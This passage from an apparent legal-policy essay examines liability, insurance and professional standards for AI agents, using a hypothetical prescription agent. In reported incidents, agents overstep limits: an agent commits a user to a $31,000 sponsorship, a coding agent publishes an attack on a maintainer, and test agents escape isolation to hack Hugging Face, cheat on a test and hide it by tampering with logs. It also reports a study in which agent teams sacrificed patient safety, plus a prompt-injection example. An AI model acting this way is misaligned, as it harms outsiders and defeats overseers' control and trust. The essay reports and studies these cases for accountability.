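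Doctors have traditionally had more protection, because courts let the profession's own customs define the standard of care. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is an exception that few courts have followed. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 people of that age. Washington's Supreme Court still held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless test that could have saved her sight.

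The timeout fault is about as rare, and the test for it is also cheap. If courts treated developers as professionals and judged them by what developers customarily do, none would be liable for skipping the test as long as they all skipped it. Professional status could therefore give developers less reason to test than ordinary negligence law does.

Custom also affects how doctors use AI. According to MedTech Dive, law scholars at Michigan and Harvard warned that doctors who follow an AI system's advice to give non-standard care risk liability if the patient is injured. The safest course is to use AI only to confirm a decision. The scholars thought AI might later become part of the standard of care, which would make relying on it a defence. A clinician who approved the agent's renewals could then escape liability for the fault too.

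Some evidence suggests that the choice of standard matters. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena studied differences in how American states define negligence by doctors. They found signs that hospital care improved after reforms that demanded higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse after reforms that arguably accepted lower ones.

### Discipline when every copy is the same

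Disciplinary boards are meant to protect the public, not to compensate victims. After a complaint, they can reprimand practitioners, order retraining, restrict their work, or suspend or revoke their licences. They can act on dangerous conduct even if it has hurt nobody, so they could deal with the 9,900 careless renewals that give no one a malpractice claim. But boards hear about few errors. *Liability Reform Should Make Patients Safer* observes that few medical injuries lead to lawsuits and even fewer reach disciplinary authorities.

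Discipline works partly because people change their behaviour to avoid punishment, and Haupt doubts that an AI system would. She suggests that boards might discipline the programmers, though this is less suitable the more a mistake results from machine learning. It suits the timeout fault reasonably well, since a programmer either chose what the agent does when the laboratory doesn't respond or forgot to.

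Suspending an agent, unlike suspending one doctor, leaves every clinic that uses it short-staffed at once. Suspending the underlying language model would also stop unrelated agents that work properly. A board that knew what caused the injuries could do far less damage by banning the agent only from renewals that follow a failed laboratory request. The injuries would stop, and staff would have to handle 10,000 renewals themselves instead of 2 million. A developer facing suspension would therefore benefit from helping the board find the cause.

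The threat of a full suspension could also persuade a developer to test before release. The developer's 2 million renewals at $2 each bring in $4m a year, and its expected loss would have to rise by $1.92m before it would buy the $0.4m broad test. A 48% chance of losing a year's revenue would be enough, ignoring the running costs a suspension would save. But a board that relies on complaints is unlikely to find hidden faults that often.

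### How few injured patients claim

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records of about 31,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. Medical reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of the 280 had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the estimated rate was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

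Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992 and found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. Eighteen patients in the sample filed claims, but reviewers found no negligence in 14 of those cases. Patients who suffered negligence but did not sue were more likely than those who sued to be old, to be on public insurance, or to have only a minor disability.

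Richard Anderson, the chairman of a malpractice insurer, criticised the New York study in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*. His company had an interest in the answer, but doctors who read the same record often disagree about whether care was negligent. Even if the reviewers had counted twice as many negligent injuries as there were, only about 3% of victims would have filed a claim.

In the prescription example, 20% of injured patients sue. If they sued at New York's rate and the other figures stayed the same, the developer's share of the harm would fall from 5% to about 0.4%. An undiscovered fault that does $5m of harm would then cost the developer about $19,000.

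### Whether the threat of claims makes care safer

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that malpractice law has a sizeable effect on safety, despite the small number of claims. They studied five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) that capped damages for pain and other non-financial losses between 2003 and 2005, and compared changes there with changes in 26 other states, using 22 measures of avoidable harm in hospitals. According to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), avoidable harm rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%.

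This method assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell in 2015, noted that some other change in the five states could be responsible, and that the measures come from hospital bills, which miss some injuries. She also found the result surprising, because insurers pay most awards and a doctor's own premium seldom depends on past claims. The increase was gradual, which Zabinski and Black, in a passage quoted in the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Medical Malpractice “Caps” Can Harm Patient Safety and Increase Health Care Costs*, take as a sign that liability encourages care in general, as well as care over particular procedures. If they are right, liability might also encourage a broad search for faults.

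Most other studies found no such effect. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and concluded that greater liability in its current form was not associated with better care. Of 12 studies that used measures such as patient safety indicators, seven found no association and five found an association in some analyses.

Needleman, who was arguing for a change to California's cap, objects that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect. He adds that in all but one of the studies of legal reforms, the estimates were consistent with worse care when liability fell. Sage and Underhill's *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warns that combining subtle legal changes with other measures of risk, such as premiums, may have biased the review towards finding no effect.

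The American military offers an unusually clean comparison because active-duty patients treated on bases cannot sue, while their families and service members treated at civilian hospitals can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences and the closure of some base hospitals to estimate that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who couldn't sue also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Military doctors are more often salaried than other doctors, and their patients are healthier, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

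The military study and the study of caps conflict less than they seem to, because Frakes and Gruber looked at outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, while Zabinski and Black found more avoidable injuries but no clear rise in deaths. For software, the most useful finding may be that doctors who can be sued order more tests. Excessive testing is expensive in medicine because a doctor has to repeat a test for every patient, but a developer can test its agent for timeouts once per version and protect every patient who uses it.

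### What anaesthetists learned from pooled claims

A profession can also learn from claims what is going wrong. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries. Serious accidents were so rare that no single hospital had enough of them to find a pattern. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the society began collecting insurers' files on finished claims in the mid-1980s. Volunteer anaesthetists read the files at the insurers' offices and filled in a standard form without names. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

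The first 900 claims included 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart had stopped suddenly during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had managed the emergencies properly by the standards of the time. A doctor who had seen only one of these cases would probably have thought it bad luck. The researchers, who had all 14, suspected that ordinary resuscitation sent too little blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

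The files also revealed a much more common problem with patients' breathing. Caplan and colleagues (1990) found in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* that breathing problems caused 34% of the injuries in 1,541 claims, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72% of those. Tinker and colleagues (1989) concluded in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* that extra monitors could have prevented 31.5% of bad outcomes of all kinds, and that the preventable ones had cost 11 times as much as the rest. The most useful monitors measured oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. The society took the project's findings into account when it wrote standards requiring these monitors.

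Deaths and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. Cheney acknowledges that this could partly reflect more claims for minor injuries. Nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given, so the project couldn't calculate rates, and it couldn't prove that monitors caused the improvement.

AI developers and their insurers could copy the method. At New York's claim rate, the prescription agent's 100 injuries would produce one or two claims, too few to reveal a pattern. If 20 agents from different companies shared the fault, their pooled files would contain about 30 claims. The files would need to include each agent's tool logs, which would also show the total number of renewals; the anaesthetists had no comparable total for their own work. But an anaesthesia claim typically took about five years to enter the database, and a developer might have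 replaced an agent's language model several times by then. Reports of near misses arrive sooner, which is one reason for confidential error reporting.

### How an insurer can require testing

Insurers built the anaesthetists' lessons into their policy conditions and premiums. Sabella (1987), in *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, says that his doctor-owned company began writing monitoring rules into anaesthetists' policies in 1975. The company also forbade anaesthetists to leave the room without a competent replacement. In 1976 they paid premiums 58% higher than the company's average doctor, and by 1987 they paid 17% less than average. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists insurers in several states that gave discounts of 15% to 25% to anaesthetists who used the recommended monitors.

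Zeitlin (1990), in *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far*, pointed out that deaths under anaesthesia had been falling since 1955, so a later drop in claims did not prove that the standards worked. Even so, the discounts show that an insurer can reward a precaution without waiting for years of claims data.

An insurer will pay for safety only to the extent that it reduces claims. If the prescription agent's developer bears 5% of the harm and has not tested, its insurer faces a 30% chance of paying $250,000, an expected cost of $75,000. The targeted test, followed by any repair, cuts that to $15,000. The insurer can therefore offer a discount of at most $60,000, while the test and the expected cost of repair total $170,000. If the developer bore all the harm, the discount could reach $1.2m, and even the broad test would be worth buying.

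Insurance therefore can't make up for patients who never claim. It helps more with developers that have too little money to fear a lawsuit.

Insurance can also add to the knowledge penalty. Insurers commonly ask applicants about known problems and may refuse to pay if an applicant hides one. A developer that has found a fault must disclose it, while one that never looked can truthfully say it knows of none. An insurer can avoid rewarding ignorance by charging more when tests haven't been done, as malpractice insurers did when monitors were missing.

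### Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, another for advertising claims only, and the third for injury and damage under product cover. By August more insurers were filing to use these exclusions.

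Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers worry because a single fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims, and there are few past losses on which to base a price. He also expects disputes about the scope of the exclusions. The broadest applies to injury "arising out of" generative AI. It is unclear whether that wording would cover the prescription agent's error, because the agent's language model is generative AI but the missing date check is in ordinary code.

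An insurance exclusion makes a rich developer pay for injuries itself, which gives it more reason to test. If a developer has only $1m, the exclusion may simply leave most injured patients uncompensated.

Insurers differ in how they treat AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their cover, although some were discussing exclusions for when one model's failure affects many companies at once. Cyber insurers were also unsure how to treat losses an agent causes while using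 access its owner deliberately gave it.

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for risks such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10m, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking stops only the failures that somebody has anticipated, as do contract terms that software enforces.

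The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, links insurance to audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents. The standard includes outside testing of an agent's tool calls. The prescription agent's job is to send renewals, so a test that looks only for forbidden calls could miss errors in how it sends them. Testers would also need to force a timeout.

### Should developers answer as professionals?

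Some scholars would hold developers to the standards of the professions their software replaces. Haupt quotes Frank Pasquale's view that the maker of a device offering diagnoses should meet the same standards as the doctor it replaces. ZwillGen suggests that developers who market agents as substitutes for professionals could owe users duties like a trustee's, even without a contract. American pension law already imposes such duties on service providers that control a plan's money. For the prescription agent, a direct duty to patients would settle the first part of a malpractice claim, which is whether the developer owed the patient a duty at all.

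The usual reply is that software developers don't form a profession. They need no particular degree or licence, and no professional body can bar them from practising. American engineering boards introduced a licensing examination in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it. Codes of ethics exist, but Haupt notes that codes for AI are hard to enforce, and she would rely on the ethics of established professions instead.

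American courts have mostly accepted the reply. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court refused to recognise "computer malpractice", reasoning that complex and important work does not by itself justify greater liability. But in 1986 an Indiana court compared hiring a programmer to hiring a lawyer or doctor.

The lack of a shared code matters less for medical software, where ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 set out how to analyse hazards and test for them. An expert could tell a court what a competent engineer would have done about an unanswered laboratory request. For a general office assistant, experts might disagree about which tests are normal, and the developer could defend itself by showing that its competitors test just as little.

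Making individual programmers liable would probably add little money for compensation, since employers generally pay for their employees' negligence. It could give an engineer a reason to refuse to approve an untested agent, but it would also apply the knowledge penalty to the engineer personally.

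## When the system acts: tools, supply chains and harm to outsiders

The prescription agent has one narrow job, and its fault comes from a missing check in one company's code. Many other agents accept whatever task a user types, work through tools that other companies own, and spend money or sign agreements on the user's behalf. They can also harm people who have never heard of them. Agents differ in these ways from software that only answers questions, and the differences expose gaps in treating them as products, services or professionals.

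### Tasks that nobody listed in advance

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao (2026) discusses the case, first reported in the *New York Times*, in *Acting with AI* and asks who should be responsible for a step that no human chose.

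A product claim is difficult here because courts judge a design partly by the product's intended uses, and developers don't list tasks like getting a user into Davos. A developer can still test the actions an agent can take in any task, such as spending, signing, publishing or deleting. A court could then treat an agent that can commit $31,000 without asking as defective, whatever the user wanted.

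Contracts need a similar change. A developer would struggle to promise good results on unknown tasks, but it can promise that the agent will never spend more than $100 without approval, and agree to refund any unapproved spending above that. A licence that lists permitted tasks is also a poor fit, because this agent acted as a travel agent, a negotiator and a bookkeeper in one night. Courts could instead set the standard of care for each act, for example by comparing the agent's negotiating with that of a competent human negotiator who had the same instructions.

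Such limits work even against faults nobody has found. A $100 cap would have stopped the sponsorship even if no tester had foreseen it.

### Authority borrowed from the user

Under agency law, a person is bound by deals that their representative had authority to make. An unauthorised deal may also bind that person if their own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had authority. If Heyneman had introduced the AI agent to the organisers as his representative, they might have had a case against him. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would give users a right to delegate their online accounts to AI agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user.

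Yao borrows two older tests to divide responsibility between user and developer. Someone who hires an independent contractor chooses the goal but not the methods, and is generally not liable for those methods. Yao treats the Davos payment as a contractor's method, because the agent chose it as a means to Heyneman's goal. The developer or deployer could be liable for allowing such commitments without a spending cap, and Heyneman would share the blame only if he had knowingly let the agent make them.

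The other test concerns employees. An employer is usually liable for an employee's wrongs at work, but not when the employee is on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. If an agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would free the user from responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The comparison with human workers fails on the question of who pays for harm, because a victim can sue a careless contractor but not software. Even if agents had legal duties of their own, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes, a company would still have to pay.

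The professional framing includes a duty of loyalty, which the *AI AGENT Act* from Senator Mark Warner's office would extend to consumer agents. This duty guards against conflicts of interest but does little about hidden faults. The prescription agent, for example, has no conflict of interest but still relies on old laboratory results.

An agent's loyalty to its user can also hurt outsiders. For example, an agent that bargains hard for its user may mislead a seller. Human professions limit loyalty for this reason, such as by barring lawyers from helping clients commit fraud. Rules for agents would need similar limits.

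### Where one company's model meets another's tool

Four organisations could each see part of the prescription agent's fault.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How its model responds to a failed request | Which tools customers will connect |
| Owner of the laboratory tool | Requests that received no answer | What the agent did next |
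| Agent developer | The whole sequence, if it forces a timeout in a test | How often each clinic's laboratory fails |
| Clinic | The age of each result, if the screen shows it | The tool calls behind the result |

The agent developer can find this fault most easily, because it chose the model and the tool and can run them together. But many general agents let users connect their own tools. With 1,000 tools to choose from, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the user may be the only person who knows which pair is in use and have no way to test it. Tools can also mislead an agent that works as designed. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from text they read elsewhere, so a seller's web page could cause an agent to make an unwanted purchase.

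Dividing liability among these companies can leave none of them with enough reason to test. Suppose together they expect to pay for 60% of the harm from the timeout fault. If the agent developer bore that whole 60%, it would buy the $0.4m broad test, which pays for itself when the buyer bears more than 43% of the harm. If three companies bore 20% each, none would buy the test alone. Buying it jointly would leave them $0.2m better off in total, but someone would have to propose it, and each would prefer the others to pay.

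Product law could treat one company as the maker of the assembled agent. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) product liability bill does this for frontier models by making the model's developer the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. That rule suits faults in the model, but for the prescription agent, the sensible choice is the company that connected the laboratory tool. Where users connect tools themselves, the maker could be the company that lets them do so.

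Contracts could require every tool owner to offer a test mode that times out, returns an error or sends old data on request, so that agent developers can create these rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The professional framing suggests that tools could also send the date and source of each result. Yao notes that a doctor who relies on a specialist must question advice that looks wrong, but can do so only if the specialist discloses any uncertainty. If tools disclosed the date and source, the agent's developer would have little excuse for ignoring them.

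### When agents work in teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that adding more agents often reduces the chances of catching a mistake. They asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent running on the same model.

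The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a budget goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. No software could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

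Teams of agents sacrificed safety far more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. But capability did not predict the gap in general. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

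Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled software, notice that it would harm patients, or repair it when they did notice. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but it shrank to four after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to repair it.

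Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and also make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of it.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts, knowing how each run had ended. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. All the agents were Claude models, and teams that mix different companies' models may behave differently.

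The legal problem is similar, because each part of a team can follow its instructions while the team as a whole is dangerous. A product claim against the maker of one part may fail because that part has no defect. Each supplier may have met its contract terms, and each agent may have stayed within its permitted tasks. Device law already makes one manufacturer responsible for the finished device, much like a safety lead. But the lead in the experiment could rewrite any file, whereas a small agent developer cannot rewrite a supplier's language model. The developer would need contracts that let it freeze the model's version or disconnect a component that fails a test.

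### Harm to people with no contract

In February 2026 an open-source software maintainer rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent. Yao recounts that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer, which its operator had not reviewed. The maintainer had not bought or used the agent, or agreed to anything.

Contract law offers almost nothing to an outsider harmed by an AI agent. Professional duties mostly protect clients, although courts sometimes extend them to others who foreseeably rely on a professional's work. Product law lets a bystander sue, but it may not cover a damaged reputation or the cost of investigating an intrusion.

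A contract between developer and deployer could protect outsiders by giving them the right to enforce its safety terms. A licence could require insurance that pays them directly, and product law could cover more kinds of loss. But all three changes would still depend on the agent being on sale or at work, and in July 2026 an agent harmed an outsider before it was either.

### The Hugging Face incident

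On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing unreleased models.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to measure their skill at cybersecurity (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack an "offshoot" of that effort.

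Other companies have had similar failures. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May.

OpenAI's test involved no sale, contract or licence, so rules that begin at deployment did not apply to it. Approval before sale would have come too late. The EU's product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service, and an unreleased model in an internal test is probably neither. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer for the agents, so it had no promise to enforce. A licensing board would not yet have known about the agents.

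Older fields regulate the testing stage. In the United States, a company needs permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics board before it tests a significant-risk device on patients. Medical students treat patients under supervision, and a hospital can be liable for their mistakes. Regulators could similarly require companies that test agents to show that their test environment is isolated, name a person who can stop the test, and carry insurance that covers harm to outsiders. Cloud providers could also write these conditions into their contracts for renting out computers.

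In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), landowners said that vibrations from test-firing a large rocket motor had damaged their well. A California appeal court treated the firing as dangerous enough for strict liability, although the motor was still being tested.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Testing an agent can itself harm outsiders, which complicates the case for making developers test more. Suppose the broad test of an agent costs $0.4m and has a 1% chance of doing $10m of damage to outsiders. If the developer must pay for that damage, the test's expected cost is $0.5m, and the share of later harm at which the test pays for itself rises from 43% to 52%. If spending $20,000 on better isolation cuts the chance of damage to 0.1%, the total expected cost falls to $0.43m and the threshold to 46%. The developer will buy the isolation only if it expects to pay for the damage.

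Liability for dangerous tests is therefore worth having, but it discourages testing if liability after release stays low. A developer that pays for all the harm its tests cause but only 5% of the harm its released agent causes would save money by testing less and releasing sooner.

Isolation can also hide faults that appear only with live tools. A developer can easily simulate a laboratory that doesn't respond, but making a test more realistic for an agent with a browser and an open-ended task usually means giving it more access, and so more ways to hurt outsiders.

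### The administration's case and Weil's objection

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former head of White House AI policy, also prefers existing liability law to new rules.

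This position has advantages. Courts can deal with accidents that no legislator foresaw, and negligence law applies even when nothing has been sold. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

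Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and a company whose agents escape from a test did not intend them to break in anywhere.

The gap extends beyond criminal law. Negligence law covers careless companies, but courts often refuse to compensate strangers for pure economic loss, which may be most of what a hacked company suffers. Hacking laws let victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but only from someone who acted with the required knowledge or intent. A careless developer whose agents cost an outsider only money could escape liability under both.

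Ohm shares some of this concern. He told Liu that existing law may well apply to the OpenAI incident but would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

The White House has put more pressure on AI companies but has made little new law. On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

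### California's rule and the suit against OpenAI

Under a California rule in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule doesn't depend on a sale, so it can apply to an internal test. But the claimant must still prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

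*LASST v. OpenAI* will test how much that helps. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing that access, in breach of California's hacking law. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

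LASST has two obstacles that the autonomy rule does not remove. California's hacking law gives civil claims to the owner or lessee of a computer, and LASST is neither, so the court may first have to decide whether the group can sue. LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. If the case depends on what OpenAI knew, the knowledge penalty applies here too, because a company that monitors its tests closely will be easier to sue than one that doesn't.

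### The bills in Congress and the model law

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December. Those that senators have introduced will lapse unless they pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | What creates liability | Does it reach internal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's autonomy rule | In force | Nothing by itself | Yes |
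| *LASST v. OpenAI* | Pending, with no reported ruling | Knowing access without permission | Yes, if the claim succeeds |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced on 1 October | Hacking by an agent whose developer lacked reasonable safeguards | Probably |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft, released in October | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Depends on the final text |
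| Strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute) | Model text for legislators | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Probably |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | In the Senate Commerce Committee since July | Breach of duties owed by agents that act for users | No |

Senator Josh Hawley calls agents "a product", but his bill with Senator Chris Murphy would amend the federal hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

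Because of the words "should have known", a developer could not escape liability by never testing for that ability. The operator's test has no such wording, so an operator benefits from not finding out. The bill would come close to filling the gap Weil describes, but only for hacking, and it would not address an old laboratory result.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would cover more kinds of harm. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc says that reasonable care would be no defence. Courts would therefore not have to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough.

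Its effect on testing would still depend on whether victims can trace the harm, as Hugging Face could but a patient with failing kidneys usually can't. Even if every patient who sued over the prescription agent won the whole award from its developer, the developer would pay for only 20% of the harm, which is too little to make the broad test worthwhile.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability only for disasters. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Unlike the institute's product liability bill, this one would not require victims to prove a defect. It treats the development of frontier models as the dangerous activity, so it could apply before release. It covers only general-purpose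 models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempts deployers and companies that build on those models.

Nothing reported about the Hugging Face incident comes near these thresholds, and neither do the prescription agent's 100 injuries. The bill would give the largest developers a strong reason to look for catastrophic failures, but it would leave developers' incentives unchanged for harms below the thresholds.

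Warner's bill relies more on registration than on lawsuits. Companies that provide consumer agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and certify that they meet the bill's duties. The FTC could remove them from the register and seek civil penalties, potentially counted per user. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that approval by a recognised certification body would create a presumption of compliance. Per-user penalties would give developers of popular agents a reason to test even if no victim sued, but the presumption might encourage them to test only what the certifier checks. The bill would not have covered OpenAI's agents, because they were not acting for consumers. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act comes closer to addressing that case, because it would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment.

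Congress could also weaken existing rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, possibly including California's autonomy rule. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing their own bills on independent testing and liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

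### A "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a standard of care that courts could apply without a new category of law. A developer would meet it by building four things into an agent:

- a request for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders
- a display of sources and uncertainty whenever someone may rely on the agent's advice
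- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- records of prompts, tool calls and approvals that nobody can alter unnoticed

A judge can check for these features without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. The features also limit harm from failures that nobody predicted. If the records are missing, Yao would let the court draw the inference least favorable to the company that should have kept them, so a developer could not protect itself by recording nothing.

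Confirming each action takes a lot of staff time when an agent does the same risky thing all day. Every prescription renewal affects a patient, and approving 2 million of them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17,000 hours. Staff who approve that many will soon stop reading them. Yao asks for checks in proportion to the risk. If the agent asked for approval only after a failed laboratory call, staff would have 10,000 requests to review, which would take about 330 hours at two minutes each. But a developer can set that trigger only if it has already found that failed calls are dangerous.

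The standard is also written for cases where a user sets the goal and can approve the next step. In OpenAI's test, the developer, deployer and user were the same company, so no one else could give approval or take on responsibility. The requirement for secure records would still have mattered, because Painter testified that the agents had tried to interfere with the logs.

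## Protecting developers who report the faults they find

A company that keeps thorough records of its tests gives future claimants more evidence to use against it. The knowledge penalty, the extra liability for having known of a fault, can therefore make a company reluctant to look for faults. Hospitals, airlines and software companies have long had this problem, and lawmakers have responded by making some of what people learn about faults confidential or inadmissible in court.

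| Protection | Who reports, and to whom | What it protects | If nobody repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on later repairs | Nobody has to report | The repair, which claimants can't use as proof of fault | There is nothing to protect |
| Legal privilege | Employees and consultants, to the company's lawyers | What they tell the lawyers, but not the facts | Protection continues |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | Clinics and hospitals, to a patient safety organisation | The report and its analysis, but not medical records | Protection continues |
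| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, to NASA | The reporter's identity | NASA can warn others but can't order a repair |
| Flaw disclosure | Outside researchers, to the company | The researcher, from some legal claims | The researcher may publish the flaw |

### Repairs after an accident

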